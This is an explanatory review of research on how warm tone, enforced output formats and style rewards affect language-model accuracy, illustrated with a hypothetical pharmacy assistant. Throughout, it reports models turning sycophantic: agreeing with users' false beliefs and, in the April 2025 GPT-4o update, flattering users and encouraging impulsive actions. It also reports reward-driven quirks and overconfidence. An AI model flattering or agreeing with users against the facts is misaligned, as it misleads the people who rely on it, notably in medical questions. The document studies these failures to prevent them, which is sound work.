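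The results were similar on the other tests that both groups used, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Across all three models, training on the corpus lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and rewriting it in a warm tone recovered 0.4 of those points. The warm version scored below the no-tone version in four of the nine comparisons, above it in four, and the same in one. In their abstract, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues state that warmth is not the root cause. They are more careful in their discussion of the results, where they attribute the losses to both the mismatched conversations and the tone.

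They explain the corpus effect by distribution shift: ShareGPT contains multi-turn conversations, while the tests consist mostly of single questions that require facts or reasoning. That is plausible, but the no-tone control shows only that fine-tuning on ShareGPT did harm, not whether the cause was the number of turns, the quality of ChatGPT's old answers or the amount of training.

### What each control can show

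The cold control and the no-tone control test different things. The warm and cold models were both trained on the same conversations in GPT-4o's words, so the conversations alone can't explain a difference in their scores. On plain questions the gap was 11.7 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 8.4 for Qwen-2.5-32B. But part of that gap could come from cold training improving accuracy. A model trained to be direct may give the right answer more often, and Llama-3.1-70B did gain 7 points from cold training. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of answers may differ in more than warmth.

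The no-tone control has no such bias toward directness, so it is the better guide to how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing warm answers over plain ones. Its weakness is that its answers and the warm ones have different authors. A third set of answers, paraphrased by a language model without changing their warmth, would separate the effect of tone from that of authorship, but neither group trained on such a set.

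Even so, the cold results limit how much the corpus can explain in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. If ShareGPT training by itself had made Qwen-2.5-32B 8 points worse, the cold tone would have had to make up about 7 of those points, because the cold model ended only about 1 point below the initial model. A similar coincidence would have had to occur with GPT-4o, which also stayed close to its starting point. The corpus more likely did little harm in this study and a great deal in the one by Shi, Mehreen and colleagues.

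### Why the corpus did more harm in one study

The amount of training is probably the main reason. Ibrahim and colleagues trained twice on 1,617 conversations, while Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained once on 15,870, nearly five times as much material even counting the repeat. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also used twice the learning rate and twice the batch size. If each step moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate, their settings allowed about five times as much total movement. Prashant and colleagues had found that the same data did far less damage at a lower learning rate, so we would expect the corpus to have a larger effect here.

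The two groups also tested mostly different models. The one they share is Llama-3.1-8B, and Ibrahim and colleagues found practically no loss on plain questions for it, which makes the disagreement look smaller. Their evidence of a loss comes from larger models, while Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, a limit they acknowledge. A small tone effect in small models doesn't contradict a larger one in Mistral-Small or Qwen-2.5-32B.

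The question formats also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models write freely on all four tests. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave a model little room to soften an answer or humour the user. These versions could easily miss an effect of tone, and little effect appeared on MMLU either. On TriviaQA, which still required a written answer, the 4-point losses in Llama and Qwen3 are close to the 4.9 points in the first study.

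However, one free-text test supports Shi, Mehreen and colleagues. In Medical-o1, models reason through 700 medical problems and GPT-4o checks the final answers. Warm rewriting changed the score by −1, −2 and 0 points, while the corpus changed it by −1, −12 and −10. This is the most direct evidence against a general tone effect, because medical questions showed the largest effect of warmth in the first study, but it again comes only from small models.

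The studies also graded answers differently. For TriviaQA, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues required the answer to match the reference apart from small differences in form, so a chatty but correct answer could fail, whereas the lenient grader in the first study would accept it. The stricter grading would exaggerate how much warmth reduces accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from scoring on every test except Disinfo, and this may have helped the initial models. Counting all versions of each question, Llama-3.1-70B refused 633 medical prompts before warmth training and only 50 afterward. If the refused questions were the hard ones, the initial model avoided errors that the warm model made. The cold model refused 710, so it would have had the same advantage.

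The wording of the test prompt may matter even more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% on GSM8K when Ibrahim and colleagues had it reason step by step, and 39% when Shi, Mehreen and colleagues told it to answer directly and concisely, without emotional language. On ten of the eleven tests, the initial Llama's scores in the fine-tuning experiment match its scores under this second prompt, which suggests that the warm models faced it too. A model trained to be warm but told to avoid emotional language may behave better in the test than it would with customers. The instruction didn't cancel the training, though, because the warm Llama still scored much higher for empathy on a set of counselling questions (4.28 out of 5, against 3.47 for the initial model).

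### Asking for warmth in the prompt

A developer can also give a model a warm tone with a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effects of a fine-tuning corpus can't be mixed in with the effects of warmth. If warmth itself lowers accuracy, a warm prompt should lower it too.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with their own warmth instructions and found a weaker and less consistent effect than after fine-tuning. In the preprint, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions, while Llama-3.1-70B gained 4.4. The losses were clearer when users stated false beliefs.

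Shi, Mehreen and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the prompts formed a scale, from no emotional language to putting emotional connection above everything else. On GPT-4o-mini, mathematics scores fell at each step of that scale, from 91.5% to 86.1%, which is the closest either study comes to a dose-response relationship. The score was lower still, at 84.6%, under the warmth prompt of Ibrahim and colleagues.

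Trivia followed a different pattern. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 73.2% to 62.0% under the same warmth prompt, but only to 72.0% under the prompt that put emotional connection first. If warmth alone were responsible, the more emotional prompt should have lowered the score by a similar amount. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt also specifies a casual style with conversational asides, and answers in that style are more likely to fail an exact match.

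Llama-3.1-8B showed yet another pattern. The warmth prompt raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues suggest that the long prompt helped the model organize its reasoning. The same model reached 77% when it could reason at length, so a simpler explanation may be that the minimal prompt had discouraged it from writing out its working. The warmth prompt lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. Its TruthfulQA score also fell by 16 points, even though each question offered just two options, so tone can affect accuracy in a multiple-choice format too.

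The choice of comparison also matters in studies of personas. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) measured the sycophancy of 13 models in 275 roles. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. Yet playing a character generally made models less sycophantic than they were with no role, except for Gemma 3 1B. Whether an agreeable persona looks harmful therefore depends on whether it is compared with a disagreeable persona or with the plain model, much as the apparent loss of accuracy from warm training depends on whether the comparison is a cold model or a no-tone one.

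### Why kindness might cost accuracy

If warmth has an effect of its own, it most likely comes from the human writing that models are pretrained on. People who want to be kind soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn these habits along with friendly wording, so training on the wording also brings out the habits, even if every training answer is accurate. Halden's copywriter could keep each warning intact and still end up with a model that avoids giving unwelcome news.

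They also point to the later stage of training in which people compare answers. If raters tend to prefer a warm answer to a correct one when they can't have both, the model learns to agree. Fine-tuning for warmth would then strengthen an existing preference. Neither group gave the same warm training to a model that had never learned from human ratings, which would be one way to separate the two explanations. If that model's accuracy fell as much, the ratings could not be the main cause.

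Both explanations predict that errors will increase most where the truth is unwelcome. There is some support for this, since the gap between warm and initial models widens from about 7 points to 11 when the user states a false belief. But errors also rose by 4.9 points on TriviaQA, where the answers, such as Yves Saint Laurent's birthplace, are unlikely to upset anyone. When asked for a word that means both a musical instrument and a quarter bottle of champagne, the warm Llama-3.1-8B answered "Flute" instead of "piccolo". Such errors look more like ordinary damage from fine-tuning, or like the carelessness of casual writing, than like tact.

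A friendly opening may also cause a model to make an error. A warm Mistral-Small answer about the Scottish National Party opened with "You're absolutely right" and went on to say that John Swinney resigned as leader in July 2000. Alex Salmond was the one who resigned, and Swinney succeeded him. Once a model has written that the user is right, it is less likely to correct the user. This could happen even if the training had taught the model only how to begin its answers.

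On plain factual questions, there is evidence that a warm tone itself lowers accuracy in some larger models, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the cold control may overstate it. In small models trained more heavily, most of the loss came from the conversations themselves rather than their tone. Halden can find out which case applies by training a second model, with the same settings, on the copywriter's answers from before she made them warm. If that model loses as much accuracy as the warm one, asking her to tone down the sympathy won't help, and the developer should change the conversations or train more gently.

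## Fixing the length and layout of answers

Halden's designer wants bullet points. The developer can ask for them in the prompt, adding software that blocks any other output if necessary, or can fine-tune the model to write them by default. Most of the research concerns formats imposed at run time, which leave the model's weights unchanged. Much of it concerns JSON, a notation that splits an answer into named fields for a program to read.

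### How a layout can change the answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, print a question that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly in free text but got wrong in a required format. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. What does she earn in a week of 45 hours? A correct answer could take any of these forms:

| Layout | Answer |
|---|---|
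| Free text | Forty hours at $10 is $400. Overtime pays 1.2 × $10 = $12, so five hours add $60. She earns $460. |
| JSON, answer first | {"answer": 460, "reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460"} |
| JSON, reasoning first | {"reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460", "answer": 460} |

In free text, the model has already written 400 for normal pay and 60 for overtime when it reaches the total, so it only has to add them. If the answer comes first, the model has to produce 460 before doing any of the working. It could easily write 450 (every hour at the normal rate) or 540 (every hour at the overtime rate), and the reason field would come too late to correct it. Putting the reason field first restores the steps, as long as the model does the working there. In any layout, a strict length limit can remove the same steps or a warning at the end.

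Software can also enforce a format through constrained decoding. At each position, the decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

where Z is the total probability the model gave to all allowed tokens. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "First", to begin its working, and 0.02 to the opening brace that JSON requires. The decoder forces the brace, and the model has to continue from an opening it would rarely have written. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that this distortion grows as Z shrinks and that it accumulates over the answer.

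The layout may also take up some of the limited capacity the model needs for the problem, since the model has to keep track of quotation marks, braces and field names while it calculates. Ray (2026) argues in *The Constraint Tax* that this matters most in small models. This explanation is plausible but harder to test than the others.

### The dispute over JSON

Tam and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, and concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. One task, Last Letter, asks the model to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, which is meant to produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply to this task. Formats did less harm in classification, where the model picks from a fixed set of labels, and JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

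On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in free text, 75% when asked for JSON of any kind, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell much further, from 87% to 23%. However, Tam and colleagues report that their parser failed on 60% of Claude's JSON answers to these problems, compared with 0.1% of GPT-3.5's. Parsing failures therefore probably caused most of Claude's drop, but they don't explain GPT-3.5's.

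The best-known rebuttal is Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, which .txt published in November 2024. The company works on structured generation, so it has an interest in the result, but the objections are specific. The JSON-mode prompt that Kurt found in the data instructed Llama-3-8B to use "the tool" without naming a tool, the fields or JSON. The scoring also favoured free text, because a second language model extracted the answers and accepted many that weren't in the requested format. On one set of recorded free-text answers, accuracy was 35% when a strict pattern was used to extract the answers and 57% when that model was used. When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks with better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher on each with enforced structure than without it (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

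In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced the finding for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks a series of swaps, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in free text and 90% in enforced JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 93% and 66%. Castillo also noticed that Kurt's "unstructured" prompts had asked for JSON on two of the tasks, so Kurt's figures for those tasks show that enforcing JSON did no harm once the prompt had requested it, but not how the request itself affects accuracy.

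### What the newer measurements show

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. They gave ten models mathematics problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles to answer in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. In the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Without enforcement, Markdown, the closest of these formats to Halden's bullets, lowered accuracy by about 3 points and JSON by about 5, though the ranking of formats varied between models and tasks.

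Structured answers were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time. Few correct answers turned wrong when the length stayed about the same, but more than 40% did at the extremes of shortening and lengthening. Shi and colleagues had found a similar pattern after fine-tuning.

Newer commercial models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when asked to use a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Four models are a small sample, but they show that requesting a format doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

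Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. If the reasoning is already fixed and the format allows the correct answer, then

probability with enforcement = probability without / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

with one Z for each token of the correct answer. No Z is above 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise. If the correct answer had a probability of 0.6 and the Zs multiply to 0.8, enforcement raises it to 0.75.

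The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which makes enforcement look better than it would to a human reader. Gemma 2 9B's GSM8K score, for example, rose from 0% to 87% when the decoder enforced JSON, but only 0.2% of its unenforced answers could be parsed as JSON. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning written inside the format. With enforcement in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63% on GSM8K when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 76% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was half a percentage point.

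The prompt can affect accuracy more than the required length or layout does. Llama-3-8B scored 2% on Last Letter when Nguyen and colleagues enforced JSON with a reason field, but 77% when Kurt tested a version of the same setup. Kurt's prompt included a worked example, while Nguyen and colleagues' prompt did not.

One of Ray's experiments seems to contradict the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar entry. When only the prompt specified the JSON, every entry was valid and 91.5% were right. When the decoder enforced the same fields, every entry was still valid but only 48% were right, so checking only validity would have missed the drop. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting. Enforcing a format shouldn't change the output if the decoder permits the text the model was about to write. This decoder may have forbidden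 something harmless, such as a particular spacing or order of fields, or the prompts may have differed.

### Formats learned in training

A format learned in training can appear in answers to any question, whereas a run-time format applies only while the developer requests it. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) introduced the term format specialization for a model that overfits to the format of its fine-tuning task and gets worse at other tasks. The overfitting happened at the very beginning of fine-tuning. The proposed remedy, ProMoT, first trains only a soft prompt, a set of adjustable numbers that the model receives along with its input. The soft prompt picks up much of the format. ProMoT then fine-tunes the model with the soft prompt attached, and the developer can remove the soft prompt afterwards. Models trained this way did about as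 well on the new task as models given ordinary fine-tuning, and their performance on other tasks fell much less.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) takes up the idea and adds that early format specialization may leave deeper knowledge intact. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, whose tuned models kept their multiple-choice scores. If models learn format early, then stopping training early, which limited the harm from new facts, would probably do little to stop a layout from spreading.

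Later studies found that trained skills can depend on the format used in training. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) tested models on a template for calling software tools that differed from the one in their training data, and reported "severe format overfitting" after standard SFT. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning scored above 90% on questions about characters' false beliefs when there were two possible answers, but training hardly improved its performance when questions about the same conversations required a list.

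GPT-5.4 nano may be a commercial example. It handled enforced JSON well, but when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation. They suspect its training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

None of these experiments isolates layout the way the no-tone control isolates tone. Halden could isolate it by training one model on its answers in prose and another on the same answers in bullets, with the wording as close as possible, and comparing the two on ordinary health questions.

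### Short answers and false statements

Asking a model for brief answers can make it more likely to accept a false claim. *Phare* (2025) compared neutral system prompts with ones that asked for concise answers, using several wordings of each, on 17 models. The concise prompts made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. A likely reason is that correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. If a customer asks which antibiotic clears a cold fastest, a model can name a drug in one word, but a correct answer has to say that antibiotics don't treat colds and preferably explain why.

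Comparisons between models are less informative because the models differ in much besides length. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test with Arabic questions, OpenAI's o3 averaged 5 words per answer and gave factually wrong answers more than 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet averaged 22 words and was wrong 36% of the time. This doesn't show that brevity caused the errors. The longer answers from Claude models tended to be partly wrong more often, since every added detail is another chance to make a mistake.

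A shorter answer can therefore be more accurate if it leaves out the claims most likely to be wrong. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to do this. They had Mistral-7B write short biographies and GPT-4 split each one into separate claims. Mistral's confidence in a claim was the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the claim was true. The researchers removed the claims with the lowest confidence until the share of correct ones, checked against Wikipedia, reached a target, and GPT-4 joined the rest into a paragraph. They fine-tuned Mistral on 3,302 such examples and tested it on biographies of 183 other people.

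| Share of facts that must be correct | No instruction (% of answers that met it) | Instruction only (%) | Instruction after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

Telling the untrained model to be more certain didn't help, but training did, most clearly at the strictest setting, where three in four answers still contained an error. At the 80% target, the gain over giving no instruction was about five biographies, which could be chance. The control is also imprecise, because the trained model would have met the 90% target more often by answering as if the user had asked for 100%, since an entirely correct answer meets both targets.

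At the same level of accuracy, the trained model's answers contained somewhat more facts than the prompted model's, so the gain didn't come only from saying less. But the method has a risk for a pharmacy that tests on biographies don't show. A warning about a rare drug interaction might be the fact the model is least sure of, and removing it would raise the answer's measured accuracy while putting the customer in more danger.

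### Where to do the formatting

Halden's bullets give the verdict first ("Together: no") and the reason afterwards. That is fine when the model only has to recall an ingredient, but when it has to add up doses from several products, it should do the calculation before giving the verdict.

The simplest approach is to have the model reason before it formats, within a single reply. Nguyen and colleagues let the model write freely and turned on the decoder only for the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens. Models with a thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before the visible answer, can also separate the two steps. In Lee and colleagues' tests, thinking significantly improved structured answers in 43 of 72 comparisons but made them worse in 11.

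A slower but safer method is to have the model answer with no mention of a format, then convert the answer in a second call. This improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 comparisons and lowered it in only two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Reddy and colleagues similarly had a 1.5-billion-parameter model draft freely before the decoder enforced JSON, which raised its score on GSM8K from 49% to 74%.

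The second call may do more than format, however. Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions after two passes than in free text alone. Either the second pass made unreadable answers readable or it changed some of them. For Halden, a careful version would be:

1. Ask for a complete answer in prose, including the working and any warnings.
2. In a second call, supply that answer and ask for the bullets, with an instruction to add nothing and keep every number and warning.
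3. Have a program compare the numbers and product names in the two versions, and show the customer the prose if any are missing. Check a sample by hand for lost warnings, which a program can easily miss.

If the extra call is too slow, Halden can train the layout into the model. The trained format should start with a free-text field for the working and end with another for warnings. Halden's app can still show the verdict at the top of the screen, because reordering finished fields doesn't change their contents.

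## Rewarding a style with reinforcement learning

Halden's developer could also use reinforcement learning to train the assistant on customers' reactions to its answers. People often choose the longer, tidier or friendlier of two answers, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score answers higher for those qualities as well as for being right.

### How a style bonus can outweigh a mistake

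Suppose a customer writes, "Antibiotics should sort out my cold by Saturday, right?" The invented scores below split the reward for each answer into two parts:

| Answer | Content | Style | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No. A virus causes colds, and antibiotics don't act on viruses." | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| "Great plan! A short course should have you dancing by Saturday!" | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

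The wrong answer scores half a point higher. Under the formula that converts scores into preferences, people would choose it about 62% of the time.

The effect on the model depends on how strongly training follows the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for training with a KL penalty:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(k · reward) / Z

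A larger k corresponds to a weaker penalty for drifting from the initial model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the initial model gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 23% of the time at k = 2 and 94% at k = 10. There is some protection if the initial model almost always answered correctly: a wrong answer it gave only once in 10,000 times would appear 1.5% of the time at k = 10.

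For small k, Shapira and colleagues derive a more general rule:

change in how often a behaviour appears ≈ k · Cov(behaviour, reward)

The covariance is positive if the initial model's answers with the behaviour score higher on average than its answers without it. The reason for the higher score doesn't matter, so if cheerful answers happen to be more complete, a reward for completeness will make the model more cheerful. Under stronger training, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average.

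A developer who adds a style bonus by hand can cap it. In the example, a bonus that never exceeds 0.9 points can't make the wrong answer score higher than the right one. A reward model has no separate style bonus to cap, so the developer has to find out how much style affects the score.

### What people prefer

The best-known measurements come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site calculates a strength score for each model from the votes, using the same formula that reward models use. In August 2024 its operators added style terms to that formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the coefficients as 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Each coefficient applies to the relative difference between the two answers on that feature. If the scaling is in standard deviations,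 as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time.

When LMSYS controlled for style on its leaderboard, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautioned that the analysis is observational. Worked reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for style may also remove some real quality.

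Tone seems to matter less than length. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of Arena answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but some of that could be because the more cheerful models were also better. In the paper's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one.

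A preference for style does the most harm when it outweighs a factual error. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring each quality separately made language models better at judging factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Halden's customers, who mostly can't check a medical claim, would probably make similar mistakes when rating answers with a thumbs-up button.

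### What reward models and judges prefer

Developers also use language models as judges, which compare or grade answers directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models and three judges with the majority view of three people, on 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

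The reward models preferred the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred it too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vague answers and for jargon. The judges chose sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models stayed close to the human rate. A developer who replaces human raters with a judge may therefore train on a stronger preference for flattery than customers have.

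Some of these preferences come from the training data. In the reward models' data, people had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased data can introduce a significant format bias even when it makes up less than 1% of the total. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models can also favour the exclamation mark in an opening such as "Sure!"

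Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either short or long. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long than when it was short.

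All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", they were on average 22.6% less accurate at scoring it above a wrong one. They also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. But a pharmacist asking whether two medicines interact would want an assistant that doesn't know to express doubt.

Fein and colleagues measured agreement with users by keeping only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then adding a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing one direction from a reward model's internal state reduced its biases about length and doubt, but using the same method to reduce agreement with wrong users had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

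Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards for 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in which a user had stated a false belief or challenged the model. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Correcting answers scored higher on most questions, but training on the rest would push a model toward agreeing with a mistake.

Researchers have begun to build tests around such conflicts. One test in *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Arena votes in which people preferred an answer even though the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favours the longer answer gets every pair wrong.

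### What happens when training follows the reward

The simplest way to optimize a reward is to have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. When Shapira and colleagues did this, generating more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreement had the higher average reward and reduced it on the others, as the covariance rule predicts.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, provide the clearest evidence that a reward for style can cost accuracy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

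new reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used three penalty levels, with four training runs at each. At the highest level (λ = 8), the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, fell from 56% to 41%. With no penalty (λ = 0), accuracy was the same as before training, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the loss. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, the same pattern seen after fine-tuning on short domain answers.

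As the model became less accurate, its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and reward models already score it lower, so a length penalty further encourages the model to state answers without qualification. This accounts for the overconfidence, but it is less clear why the model also got more facts wrong.

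They call the wider problem reward bias substitution, because correcting one preference in a reward can make training push harder on another. In a separate analysis of advice to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore also favour sycophancy, though the trained Llama showed no significant change in sycophancy. If Halden penalizes long answers to suit phone screens, it should test the trained assistant's answers, because checking the reward alone would miss such shifts.

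### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In the pharmacy example, this would be like adding a second style column to the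 table while keeping the points for content the same.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, a live comparison with the old version, seemed to like it. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

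Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a first statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and hallucination as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before launch.

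This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company didn't report results for a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed to the problem. The case shows that a model can receive good approval ratings and still have a serious fault in its behaviour. OpenAI didn't publish accuracy figures, so we don't know how many more facts the model got wrong.

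### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI found that a reward for personality had led its models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. To find out why, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

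OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of the creatures became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. For example, mentions could triple from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it.

Reused training data could then spread the habit further. Developers often reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for SFT, and these can include phrases like "little goblin" that were rewarded under another personality. OpenAI found many such examples in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but even without it, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

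OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The case shows a style spreading, but OpenAI reports no test in which answers mentioning goblins had more errors. It also doesn't describe a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence for the spread is the parallel rise in the two conditions. The case still gives Halden a reason to be careful about rewarding jokes in an optional "chatty" mode, because the jokes might turn up in answers about overdoses.

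### A reward for empathy

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, who added the no-tone control to the research on warmth fine-tuning, also tried to produce empathy through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 prompts in which a person describes an emotional situation. For each prompt, the model wrote eight completions, each with a short analysis of the person's feelings followed by a reply.

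A second language model scored each completion on whether the analysis showed an understanding of the person, whether the reply was well and warmly expressed, and whether it met the person's unspoken need. The empathy reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which stays low if any score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.63, so extra warmth couldn't make up for a misunderstanding. The total reward also included a rating of general quality and a small penalty for very long completions. The quality rating covered accuracy, but the scoring model had no reference answer, so errors it missed did not lower the reward.

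The table compares the result with the warm SFT on ShareGPT conversations:

| Test | RL on Qwen2.5-7B, before and after | Change | Change after warm SFT (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounselBench, empathy (out of 5) | 3.59, 3.92 | +0.33 | +0.81, +0.05, +0.94 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (%) | 35, 29 | −6 | −6, −9, −5 |
| MASK, honesty under pressure (%) | 26, 20 | −6 | −8, +34, −11 |
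| TruthfulQA, misconceptions (%) | 77, 77 | 0 | −9, −6, −2 |
| GSM8K, mathematics (%) | 87, 87 | 0 | +2, −3, −23 |
| MedQA, medical knowledge (%) | 61, 63 | +2 | −3, −4, −9 |
| Medical-o1, medical reasoning (%) | 36, 35 | −1 | −2, −14, −10 |
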